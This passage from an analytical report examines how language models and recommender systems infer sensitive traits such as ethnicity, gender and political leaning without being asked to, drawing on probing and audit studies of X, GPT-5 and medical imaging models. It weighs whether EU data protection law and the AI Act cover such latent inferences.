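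The test would also be hard to apply predictably, because a provider must classify its system before selling it, but how much control users have may depend on how each school sets it up. It would leave borderline judgements to providers, who have an interest in finding that their systems pose little risk.

Removing the profiling rule alone might not help the maths app either, because the app evaluates individual pupils and would be hard to classify as merely procedural or preparatory. Lawmakers who want to ease the rules for such systems would do better to change the exemptions or give less risky systems lighter duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains more broadly that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real".

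### When the rules apply

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules but not the three bans on inferences.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on crime prediction, inferring emotions and inferring sensitive traits |
| 2 December 2027 | The rules for uses in Annex III, including the profiling rule in Article 6(3) |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law |
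| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the bans would begin on 2 August 2026, shared among the EU's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. A further ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 but doesn't depend on what a system infers about people.

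One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new copies. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

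A private employer that buys version (b) in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting the AI Act's high-risk duties, although the GDPR would still apply. The amendment does not specify whether retraining the model every year on new employee records counts as a significant change in design. The Article 5 bans have no such exception for older systems, so an employer can't keep using a camera that infers its workers' emotions just because it bought the camera before the ban.

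## What do models infer about people without being asked?

The AI Act's profiling rule depends on what a provider intends its system to evaluate. Models also infer traits that nobody intended them to evaluate, and researchers have measured this in real products as well as in the laboratory.

### Guessing on request

In the best-known early test, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues explicitly asked language models to guess traits such as the author's location, income and sex from the comments in 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was right about 85% of the time with its first guess and about 95% of the time within three guesses. The researchers estimated that the models worked at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times as fast. They scored the guesses against hand-assigned labels, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with careful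 human readers, who can also be wrong.

Anyone can read a stranger's old comments and draw conclusions about that person. A model can do this at a hundredth of the price, so a company can do it to every user of a forum.

*Language Models Model Us*, a forum post from the same period, reports that an OpenAI model could accurately infer demographic information about people from their essays alone. It also reports that an early version of GPT-4 named the blogger Gwern, with 92% confidence, as the author of a 300-word comment. Gwern has published a great deal online, so this is weak evidence that a model could identify ordinary users.

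By 2026, good models could easily make this kind of guess, at least when the clues were as strong as the deliberately stereotyped ones in the résumés Tan and colleagues used.

These results show what a model can infer when asked to guess, but not whether it makes such inferences when asked for something unrelated, such as a recipe. Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAIQ* that bias audits mostly use prompts that mention a demographic trait, and so don't test whether models infer one from a neutral question. They call such inference "epistemic overreach".

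### Advertising labels

*Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) arranges four kinds of system on a scale from deliberate to inadvertent profiling. Its main case is X (formerly Twitter), because X has published more than most platforms about how its systems work.

X's advertising system is one of the more deliberate cases. In June 2025 the group AI Forensics, which Bouchaud works with, reported that X let advertisers target or exclude users by labels that correspond to protected traits. According to the two researchers, the energy company TotalEnergies excluded people interested in Green politicians and "kosher" products, and Dell excluded people who engaged with content labelled "#lesbian". The European Commission excluded users from its own advertisements by labels that X supplied, such as "fascist" and "communist". Nine organisations have complained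 to national regulators under the Digital Services Act, which bans advertising based on profiling that uses sensitive data.

These inferences are overt, and anyone with an advertiser's account could see them. They may be wrong, since some people follow politicians they detest. X could remove the labels without affecting anything except its advertising.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, has to infer which of its users usually disagree with each other. Volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, other volunteers rate them, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

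It does this from the ratings alone. A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and the system predicts the rating that rater *r* will give note *n* as

predicted rating = β₀ + βₙ + βᵣ + θₙ · θᵣ

Here β₀ is a baseline, βᵣ is how lenient the rater is, and βₙ is how helpful people find the note regardless of their views. The last term covers all the effects of viewpoint. Each rater has a position θᵣ and each note a position θₙ, and the term raises the prediction when the two have the same sign.

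A made-up example shows why the system needs raters' positions. The baseline is 0.6, each rater's position is either +0.5 or −0.5, and leniency is left out. Note A has βₙ = 0.2 and θₙ = 0, so both sides rate it 0.8. Note B has βₙ = 0 and θₙ = 0.8, so one side rates it 1.0 and the other 0.2. If 90% of the people who rate both notes are on the side that likes B, B has the higher average, 0.92 against 0.8. X would still favour A, because it selects notes by βₙ.

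The formula contains no political variable. To find out what the positions represent, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, refitted the model to 133 million ratings by about 821,000 people. They separately estimated the politics of each account whose posts had attracted notes, based on which members of parliament the account follows. In 13 countries, an account's place on the main national political divide predicted whether the notes on its posts had positive or negative positions (θₙ). The average AUC was 0.81, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative position, and 94.6%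 of notes on posts by Democrats had a positive one.

There is less evidence about the raters themselves. X doesn't publish anything about their politics, so the researchers could not check a rater's position against the person's own views. As a proxy, they used the political slant of the news outlets that American contributors cite in their notes, which has a correlation of 0.74 with the contributors' positions. This makes it likely that θᵣ tracks political opinion in the United States, but the researchers' later statement that the scales "align closely with users' actual political leanings" goes a little further than their data.

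Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and concluded that one axis is too few. They found a second axis of disagreement, which also predicts how people rate notes on COVID and Ukraine when the model is fitted without those topics. Among heavily rated notes that barely divide people politically, the share that X published fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement along the second axis grew. A rater's single number on X's scale therefore summarizes at least two kinds of disagreement, only one of which is political.

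X calculates a score for each person that largely reflects politics, so this is an overt inference even though the score has no label. The inference also affects what everyone else sees. In the weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of proposed notes about the election were published, compared with 14.7% of all notes in that period.

### A political direction in "Who to Follow"

X also recommends accounts to follow, and here nobody needs to know anyone's politics. The recommender represents every account as a list of 256 numbers, which engineers call an embedding. To decide whether to recommend account *t* to user *s*, it calculates

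score = (φₛ + φ_w) · φₜ

where φₛ and φₜ are the two accounts' lists and φ_w is a list for the "Who to Follow" relation itself. The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results. X has published this design but not the numbers.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, reconstructed the positions of accounts in X's recommender system. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser plug-in that recorded more than 2.5 million recommendations. The researchers then searched for the positions of 26,509 accounts that best predicted those recommendations and who followed whom. To test the result, they mixed recommendations they had held back with 100 accounts that X had not recommended, all followed by someone the volunteer already followed. The reconstruction ranked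 a real recommendation first 72.5% of the time. On a broader test its AUC was 0.70, so it is a useful but far from exact approximation of X's system.

Next they looked for the direction in this 256-dimensional space that best matched the left-right scores available for 8,249 of the accounts. Its correlation with those scores was 0.887. Other directions correlated with hostility to elites (0.863), interest in news (0.848), popularity (0.730), age (0.562) and gender (0.384). The left-right direction was largely separate from those for age and gender, so its correlation with political leaning did not simply reflect differences in how people vote by age or gender.

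A search through 256 dimensions will always find some correlation. With 8,249 accounts, chance alone would produce one of about √(256 / 8,249), or 0.18. When the researchers shuffled the scores to check this, they found a correlation above 0.194 less than 1% of the time. The actual result, 0.887, is too large to be due to chance.

A more serious concern is that the two measurements overlap. The left-right scores come from which politicians people follow, and the reconstructed positions also depend heavily on who follows whom, so some of the agreement may come from the shared data. The researchers also compared the words and hashtags used by people at the two ends of the direction, and these fitted the political reading. They argue that if part of X's data is enough to produce a political direction, the full system can produce one too. That seems right, but the figure of 0.887 was measured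 on the reconstruction, not on X's own system.

The volunteers were not typical either. Those who answered a survey tended to be left-leaning men over 35. The plug-in also recorded only what volunteers saw in a browser.

Unlike Community Notes, the recommender has no single number that represents a person's politics. The information is spread across 256 numbers, and someone has to already know people's politics to find it. This is a latent inference. It is hard to say whether it counts as processing political opinions, and either answer has uncomfortable consequences.

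### Taking the politics out

An encoded trait might have no effect on what a system does. To test this, the researchers removed the political direction and looked at whether the recommendations changed. If **w** is the direction, with length 1, each account's position becomes

φ′ = φ − (φ · **w**) **w**

which leaves everything about the account except its place along **w**. Other directions can carry weaker traces of the same trait, so they searched again and removed the next best direction, and continued until the strongest remaining correlation was no better than chance.

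The researchers then generated 50 recommendations per user with the original positions and 50 with the altered ones. With the altered positions, the recommended accounts were more politically varied, by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.477). The topics those accounts posted about barely changed (a similarity of 0.948, where 1 means identical), and the match between users' interest in news and that of the recommended accounts barely changed either. Removing the left-right direction changed the recommendations more than removing any other attribute they tried.

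So the political information affected what the reconstructed recommender suggested. The experiment is weaker evidence that platforms could remove this information without making their recommendations worse. The altered positions carried 20.6% less information about which accounts X had actually recommended, and people might not want to follow the new suggestions even if the topics were similar. For example, someone who likes left-wing commentary on pensions may not want to read right-wing commentary on the same subject. Only a trial on the live platform could settle this, and X has not run one with the researchers.

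The method also needs political scores for thousands of ordinary users, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think a platform could hardly collect without breaking the GDPR. They suggest instead training the recommender so that it cannot predict the leanings of politicians, whose views are already public.

### Chatbots and stereotyped topics

Chatbots are at the far end of the scale. The evidence about them comes mostly from other companies' models rather than from X's chatbot, Grok. The exception is a "romance" persona for Grok, which was instructed to find out the user's sexual orientation, but this is asking rather than inferring.

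In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether a user's interests change how a model internally represents the user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, the user says hello, sometimes stating an age group, gender, race or social class, then asks six times for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The topics are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup or beer. The researchers ran the conversations through three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and analyzed them with probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a trait in the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

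The probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations when the user brought up stereotypically Asian topics without mentioning race, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. But when the user asked "What is my race?", no more than 2% of any model's answers named the stereotyped group.

Less direct requests could reveal the inference. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. So asking the agent whether it has guessed an applicant's ethnicity is a nearly useless check for the employer in version (c).

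Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When white or non-binary users discussed topics stereotypically linked to another group, Gemma's probe placed them in that group in more than half of the conversations and in their stated group in fewer than 40%. The probe showed the same pattern for users of any race whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. Stereotypes had less effect on Llama, but its probe still assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

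The researchers could partly correct this by adding the probe's direction for a group to the model's internal numbers. This worked well when they pushed the model towards a group the user had stated. When the user had not stated a group, pushing the model towards "no information" did not work, and its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

The method weakens the claim that the models did all this unprompted. Before each reading, the researchers added the words "I think the race of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, so the probe read the model when the text called for a guess. The probes for Llama and Gemma also gave some odd readings, tending to classify the user's age as "child" in neutral conversations. And six stereotyped requests in a row is more than most real conversations contain.

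### From sports to career advice

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, measured what models infer about users without asking the models to infer anything. They trained probes, which read a model's internal activations, on 2,500 short messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. They then applied the probes to messages that mentioned only a name, a job or a hobby. In Alibaba's Qwen3, the gender the probe detected for 50 occupations correlated at 0.866 with the actual share of women in those jobs in the United States. In Mistral's Magistral, the probe matched the most common gender for a first name with an AUC of 0.989 and the most common race for a surname with an AUC of 0.984.

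They also tested whether such cues affect advice. They gave GPT-5 a system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, which included a sport the user practises as a remembered fact. The user then asked which of two jobs would suit them better, one stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female, and told the model to name only one. The researchers ran each of 200 such pairs five times.

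When its memory included a male-associated sport, GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job 82.7% of the time. With a female-associated sport, it did so substantially less often, but the paper gives two conflicting accounts of how much less. According to the main text, GPT-5 recommended male-stereotyped jobs in 62.5% of these cases, a difference of about 20 percentage points. According to a figure caption, the percentages count recommendations that fit the stereotype, so GPT-5 would have recommended female-stereotyped jobs 62.5% of the time and male-stereotyped ones 37.5%, a difference of about 45 points.

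When users instead asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. Testers who only used prompts that state the user's gender would have found almost nothing to object to.

Names had an effect too, though the researchers tested only ten of them, and on sports rather than careers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to those with male-sounding names.

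The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 infers the user's gender from the sport and then picks a job to match. A model could associate wrestling with physical jobs directly, just as it might value a robotics club on a résumé for its own sake, and OpenAI doesn't let outsiders read GPT-5's internal numbers to check. In open models, the researchers changed the model's guess about the user's first name by pushing its internal numbers along the gender direction, so models can use that direction. Nobody has yet shown that sports affect career advice through the gender direction.

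The forced choice probably enlarges the effect. Someone who asks a chatbot about careers normally gets several suggestions and some questions back.

### Why prediction leads to inference

The recommender had to predict clicks, and the language models had to predict words. Profiling people was not part of either task, but people's traits affect both what they click and what they write.

A small example shows how a political scale can appear in a recommender whose developers never mention politics. Suppose half of the users are left-wing and half right-wing. Left-wing users share article 1 with a probability of 30% and article 2 with a probability of 5%, and for right-wing users it is the other way round. A recommender that treats everyone alike predicts 17.5% in every case and is always 12.5 points off. Now give each user a number *u* and each article a number *a*, and predict

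probability of sharing = 0.175 + u · a

If *u* is 0.354 for left-wing users and −0.354 for right-wing ones, and *a* is 0.354 for article 1 and −0.354 for article 2, the product is always 0.125 or −0.125 and every prediction is exactly right. Training adjusts the numbers only to reduce errors, but *u* ends up recording which side each user is on. Reversing all the signs would give the same predictions, because they don't depend on which side is called "left".

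In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a model on the content that nearly 40,000 X users had shared. Basic recommendation principles were enough to place the users from left to right, independently of age and gender. Community Notes and "Who to Follow" produce the same kind of result.

Predicting the next word gives language models a similar incentive, as the earlier formula showed. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a theory of why they often encode concepts as directions. In a simplified model of language, both the goal of predicting the next word and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, favour these linear representations. That would help explain why simple probes can read them.

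The content of the associations seems to come from the training text. This can be checked for OLMo 2 because its developers publish the text they trained it on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a sample of 10 billion tokens of that text and estimated what share of the people who practise each sport or job in it are women. Those shares correlated with the gender that a probe detected when a user mentioned the same sport or job, at 0.776 for sports and 0.795 for jobs. These correlations are consistent with the model learning the stereotypes from its training text, but the researchers did not retrain it on different text to confirm this.

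Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that systems that predict behaviour "inevitably" learn political opinions and other sensitive traits. Their argument supports this for traits that strongly affect the behaviour, but it is weaker for traits that hardly matter to the prediction. In their own reconstruction of "Who to Follow", the correlation for gender was less than half that for politics.

### Where the effects are small

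The same argument suggests that a trait should matter less when a prompt already contains the facts relevant to the answer. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) studied such prompts, in which users asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request for a fully described job, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The researchers signaled the user's race or gender through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement. They also used dialect to signal race. The study covered 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2, making it far larger than the careers test.

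For each request, they measured how much a cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue, then compared the pattern of shifts for Black and white users. The patterns for the two groups had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while different types of cue for the same race had a correlation of only about 0.66. So adding a name to the prompt changed the answers in nearly the same way whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. On average, names and earlier conversations produced little or no difference between the two groups.

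This conflicts less with the surname result in Magistral than it seems to. Tonneau and colleagues used first names, which may be weaker clues to race, and a model can encode a trait without using it to answer a particular question. They also asked for a single number or a yes-or-no answer, which leaves less room for stereotypes than a story or a list of suggestions.

Dialect and explicit statements of race produced differences more often, though not always in the same direction. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues made the answers more favourable to Black users and others made them less favourable. An auditor who tested only first names could honestly report that race doesn't affect a model's answers, even though rewriting the same questions in African American English could show that it does.

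## Does an unstated inference inside a model count in law?

X's "Who to Follow" recommender appears to place users on a left-right political scale. No label records this scale and, as far as anyone outside X knows, no engineer asked for it. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifically addresses traits that a model encodes without stating them. Courts and regulators will have to decide whether rules about inferences cover such traits.

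"The model knows her ethnicity" can describe at least five situations. Take an applicant whose résumé goes to the employer's agent in version (c).

1. Her ethnicity is recoverable from the input. The résumé lists Tamil, and a reader could work out the rest.
2. It is decodable from the model's internal state. A probe can read it from the numbers the model computes while it processes the résumé.
3. The model uses it in producing the output. Her rank would be different if the model had not encoded her ethnicity.
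4. The agent states it, for example in a note that she is "probably Tamil".
5. Someone stores it or acts on it. The employer's software saves the note as a label, or a manager rejects her because of it.

An inferred ethnicity is latent if it is only decodable from the model or used by it, and overt if it is stated or stored. Each of these degrees usually builds on the one before, but an agent can also remark on an applicant's ethnicity and then rank her on her test score alone.

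### Almost everything is recoverable

The simplest rule would be that a legal inference begins as soon as the trait can be recovered from the input. This rule would cover even vital signs and medical scans. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reported that trained neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists widely believe to be almost impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms. A model given only the patient's age, sex, diseases and build reached 0.65, so these factors do not explain the result. Predictions were better than chance even when the images were shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

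Some scans reveal less. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that AI predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race much less accurately. The race predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

If recoverability were the test, a hospital would count as inferring a patient's race by storing an X-ray that no software ever opens. The points rule in version (a) would also count as inferring ethnicity, because it receives the same résumés as the agent. Recoverability can be a reasonable test for a rule about holding sensitive data, and Article 9 of the GDPR comes close to using it. But recoverability is the same whichever model processes the data, so it can't distinguish a model that infers someone's ethnicity from one that doesn't.

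A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this precise. For an input X, a trait T and any computation f,

I(f(X); T) ≤ I(X; T)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A model's internal state is the result of a computation on its input, so it can't hold more information about the applicant's ethnicity than the résumé did. The model brings general knowledge, such as who tends to speak Tamil, but no further facts about her. By this measure, a model that has worked out her ethnicity is never ahead of the unread résumé.

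### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages, which formally contain the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. They propose measuring what a limited reader can extract. First one chooses a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear classifiers. Then

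usable information = H(T) − H(T | X)

where each H is the average surprise of the best reader in V, first without the data and then with them. A reader's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer, so confident mistakes cost a lot.

Suppose half of all applicants have a trait. Without any data, the best a reader can do is say 50% every time, which gives a surprise of exactly 1 bit. A reader of the raw résumés is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, so it is calibrated. Its average surprise is

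−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits

and it gains 0.28 bits. A similar reader of the model's internal state is right 85% of the time with 85% confidence. Its surprise is 0.61 bits and its gain is 0.39. The model has added no information about anyone, but it has made the trait easier to read by 0.11 bits.

This suggests a better legal test than recoverability. Under it, a model would have inferred a trait if its internal state made the trait easier to read than the input did. Neither the points rule nor the stored X-ray would meet this test.

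Probe results need to be compared with predictions made from the input alone, but researchers often leave this comparison out. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reexamined well-known probes that read users' age, gender, education and social class from a Llama 2 chatbot with 0.94 to 0.98 accuracy. A simple program that counted short sequences of characters or words in the same conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these traits, so the probes' high scores don't show whether the model represents its users.

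A fairer test trains the probe on one kind of text and tests it on another, where the wording of the training text no longer helps. Garg reports that probes for whether a statement is true, trained on comparisons of numbers, were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, while a text-only program trained the same way scored 49%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti similarly tested language models with probes trained on explicit statements and applied to indirect cues. A program that only counts words, trained on statements like "I am a woman", would not learn that a mention of ballet can be a cue to gender, so their result is better evidence of inference than a high score on conversations full of obvious clues.

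Usable information is flawed as a legal test because the result depends on which readers the test permits. If a better program also reads the trait from the raw résumés with 85% accuracy, the gain of 0.11 bits disappears, even though the model hasn't changed. A company could also pass a test that permits only simple readers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information (2026)* explains that a system can hold a lot of information about a trait in a form that simple readers can't extract. A law would therefore have to specify the reader, or at least who chooses it.

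### What the X-ray studies found about use

A trait can be easy to decode and still have no effect. Suppose a disease model's final internal state consists of two numbers, h₁ for fluid around the lungs and h₂ for race, and that its score is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

If w₂ is zero, a probe can read race perfectly from h₂ even though race doesn't affect the score (assuming h₁ doesn't also depend on it). If w₂ is 0.3, race does affect the score. The probe gives the same result in both cases because it reads only the h's.

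Researchers have argued about this distinction since the first X-ray results. In an early version of their work, Gichoya and colleagues reported that race was readable from networks trained only to detect disease, and concluded that such networks were likely to "incorporate these cues in their decision making". Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, thought this conclusion went too far. They froze all but the final layer of several networks and retrained that layer to predict race from chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC for each group.

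| What the network had learned beforehand | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting disease in X-rays | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Classifying everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random numbers) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs was never trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to use race in diagnosis. Yet race could be decoded from it almost as well as from the disease model. Decoding race from a model therefore doesn't prove that the model uses it, although a model can't use race unless race can be decoded from it.

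Glocker and colleagues also tested directly whether disease models used race. They trained a network to predict race, sex and disease together, and found that race and disease mostly lay along different directions in its internal state. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects. Even after they corrected for differences in age and in how common the disease was, the models still detected fluid around the lungs less well in Black patients.

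Later studies have strengthened the case that models use the demographic traits they encode, more for age and sex than for race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared many versions of the same disease models. When age or race was easier to read from a version, that version tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.82 for age in one task and 0.71 for race in another. Yang and colleagues concluded that the models use demographic shortcuts. This is plausible, but a correlation across models doesn't show what any one model does, and they note that a model may encode a trait without using it.

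Gaps in error rates are also ambiguous evidence of whether a model uses race. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models (2026)* covers 299 chest X-ray models tested at two hospitals. None was significantly worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones for either race, but false-positive rates differed significantly between the races for 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. This can happen if everyone in one group gets slightly higher scores, because a single cut-off then wrongly flags more of that group's healthy members. The higher scores could come from the model using race or from other differences between the groups' scans.

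In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tested whether models use information by removing it, though only for age and sex. He erased the directions for both from six medical image models and retrained a simple disease classifier on what was left. Accuracy fell in all twelve settings, by up to 0.09 AUC. The drop may mean that the classifier treats older-looking eyes as diseased, a shortcut that harms healthy older patients. It may also mean that glaucoma and ageing change the eye in similar ways, so that erasing age also erases real signs of the disease.

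To separate shortcuts from genuine signs of disease, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Within these pairs, age and sex no longer predict who is sick, so a shortcut based on them stops helping, while genuine signs of disease remain useful. The loss in AUC from erasure fell below 0.005, the smallest effect the test could detect, which points to shortcuts. Sharma tested classifiers he had trained himself on top of the models, so a hospital's finished product might behave differently.

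The same ambiguity would affect a lawsuit about hiring. If version (b) predicts departures less accurately after an expert erases gender, the model may have been penalising women, or the erasure may have also removed information about night shifts that helped predict departures regardless of gender.

### Reading the law by purpose

On a purposive reading, an inference requires an objective to evaluate the person, so a by-product of some other task doesn't count.

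The best support for this is the phrase "to evaluate" in the definition of profiling, which the European Commission interprets by looking at a system's purpose. X's recommender aims to predict whom people will follow. On this reading, it does not evaluate their politics by learning a political direction along the way, just as a shop does not evaluate its customers' health by keeping sales records.

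On a purposive reading, the recommender and the hiring agent still fall within the definition of profiling, because predicting someone's interests and ranking applicants are both evaluations. But the additional inference about politics or ethnicity falls outside it, and only that inference would bring in the stricter rules of Article 9.

Under this approach, providers do not have to search a model for every trait it might have inferred, and the law does not cover ordinary language comprehension.

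The weakness of the purposive reading is that it takes the evaluation requirement from the provision on profiling and applies it to Article 9, which covers data "revealing" certain traits and doesn't mention evaluation. The CJEU has also held that it makes no difference whether a company was looking for the sensitive information. A court could accept the purposive reading for profiling and still reject it for Article 9.

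### Reading the law by effect

An effects reading is based on what the processing makes possible, so it builds on the OT ruling about data that reveal a trait indirectly. The operative part of the Meta ruling, as given on FRA's page, applies Article 9 where processing "allows information falling within one of those categories to be revealed".

The law firm VBB's alert *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* concludes that in machine learning, deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough, because an application may still use proxies for them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti go further and argue that a recommender that encodes politics performs the kind of "intellectual operation" the Court described.

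That goes beyond the existing case law, though the extension is reasonable. In the pharmacy case, anyone who read an order could connect the customer with the medicine and its uses. Nobody can tell that an account holder is a socialist by looking at the account's 256 numbers. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the numbers hold almost no usable information for a human reader but a great deal for a researcher with a probe. The Court's best-known passages refer to deduction without specifying who must be able to make it or with what tools.

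Whether an unstated inference counts often won't matter, because the input, such as a résumé that lists Tamil as a language, may already fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. The question matters most when no single item reveals the trait and it can be inferred only from the model's combination of hundreds of items.

Some doubt that data protection law covers even openly generated inferences. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs (2026)* follows Wachter and Mittelstadt in arguing that the GDPR gives people rights over the data they provide but "virtually no protection" against what a model infers from them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings on Article 9 since 2022. It is more accurate for inferences that nobody has written down, which an individual can do little about.

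The table applies both readings to the applicant's ethnicity in version (c).

| Her ethnicity is | Purposive reading | Effects reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable from the résumé | No inference | Article 9 may cover the résumé itself, if the link is strong enough |
| Decodable from the model | No inference | Arguable |
| Used in the ranking | No inference, unless someone intended it | Probably covered |
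| Stated by the agent | Probably an inference, even if nobody asked for it | Covered |
| Stored or acted on | Inference | Covered |

### The double bind

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti think bad results follow whether or not the GDPR is read to cover latent profiling. If it doesn't cover it, a platform can use explainability tools to find the variables that correspond to political opinion, exploit them for targeting, and maintain that it never profiled anyone. If it does, a vast range of AI systems becomes unlawful, since any model that predicts human behaviour well enough will pick up some protected traits.

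The evasion they describe would be harder than they suggest. A company that searches for the political direction and then targets people along it has the objective of evaluating their politics, so even a purposive reading would cover it. The real gap concerns a company that never looks for that direction, but trains its model to maximise clicks, lets the model sort people by politics if that helps, and has no document that mentions politics.

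The other half of the dilemma is more serious, though "unlawful" needs some qualification. Article 9 allows processing sensitive data with explicit consent. X could plausibly ask the volunteers who rate Community Notes for consent, a remedy Bouchaud and Ramaciotti mention. But a person can't easily consent to every trait that a language model might encode, because nobody has a complete list. The employer's applicants would also have little real choice. The exception for residual sensitive data in the EU's Digital Omnibus might help developers, but lawmakers have not adopted it, and it concerns data that developers try to remove. Developers have a reason to keep a latent trait that makes a product work better.

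If regulators applied the broad reading literally, they would have to treat a chatbot that suggests recipes much like a system that sorts voters. They don't have the staff for that, so they would choose whom to pursue, and companies would learn the law's real scope from those choices.

### Use as the threshold

A middle position would cover traits that a model uses but not those it merely encodes. This fits the harm well, since an applicant is not harmed if the model encodes her ethnicity in numbers that never affect her rank. It would also exclude the photograph-trained network that happened to make race readable in X-rays.

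But a model can use a trait only slightly, and an exact test of use would find tiny effects in almost every model. A law would need to set a minimum effect and have a reliable way to measure it. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares thirteen methods for detecting shortcuts in medical image models. Three of them detected a shortcut every time in data that contained none. A regulator who relied on one of those three would conclude that a system used a trait even when it did not.

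A model can also treat groups differently without any inference that researchers can find. Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess users' race from the same prompts they had used to test the models' advice. OLMo 2 never identified a user who wrote in African American English as Black, but the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. The wording itself may have caused the change. The test isn't conclusive, because Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a model can encode a trait it doesn't report when asked. Still, a rule that requires proof of an inferred race could fail to protect users who get worse advice because of how they write. Discrimination law suits such cases better because it can focus on the difference in treatment.

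Some uses of an unstated inference are also beneficial, as with the question about the broken insulin pump. A use threshold therefore works better if the law limits it to certain consequences, such as decisions about jobs, credit or housing. Article 9 has no such limit, so lawmakers would have to add one.

Outsiders may not be able to check whether a system uses an inference. X has published much of its recommender's code, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found thirteen points on the live path where the code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and became harder after X added its language model, Grok. If the person who complains has to prove that the system used an inference, a company can defeat the complaint by not publishing its code.

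### Knowledge as the threshold

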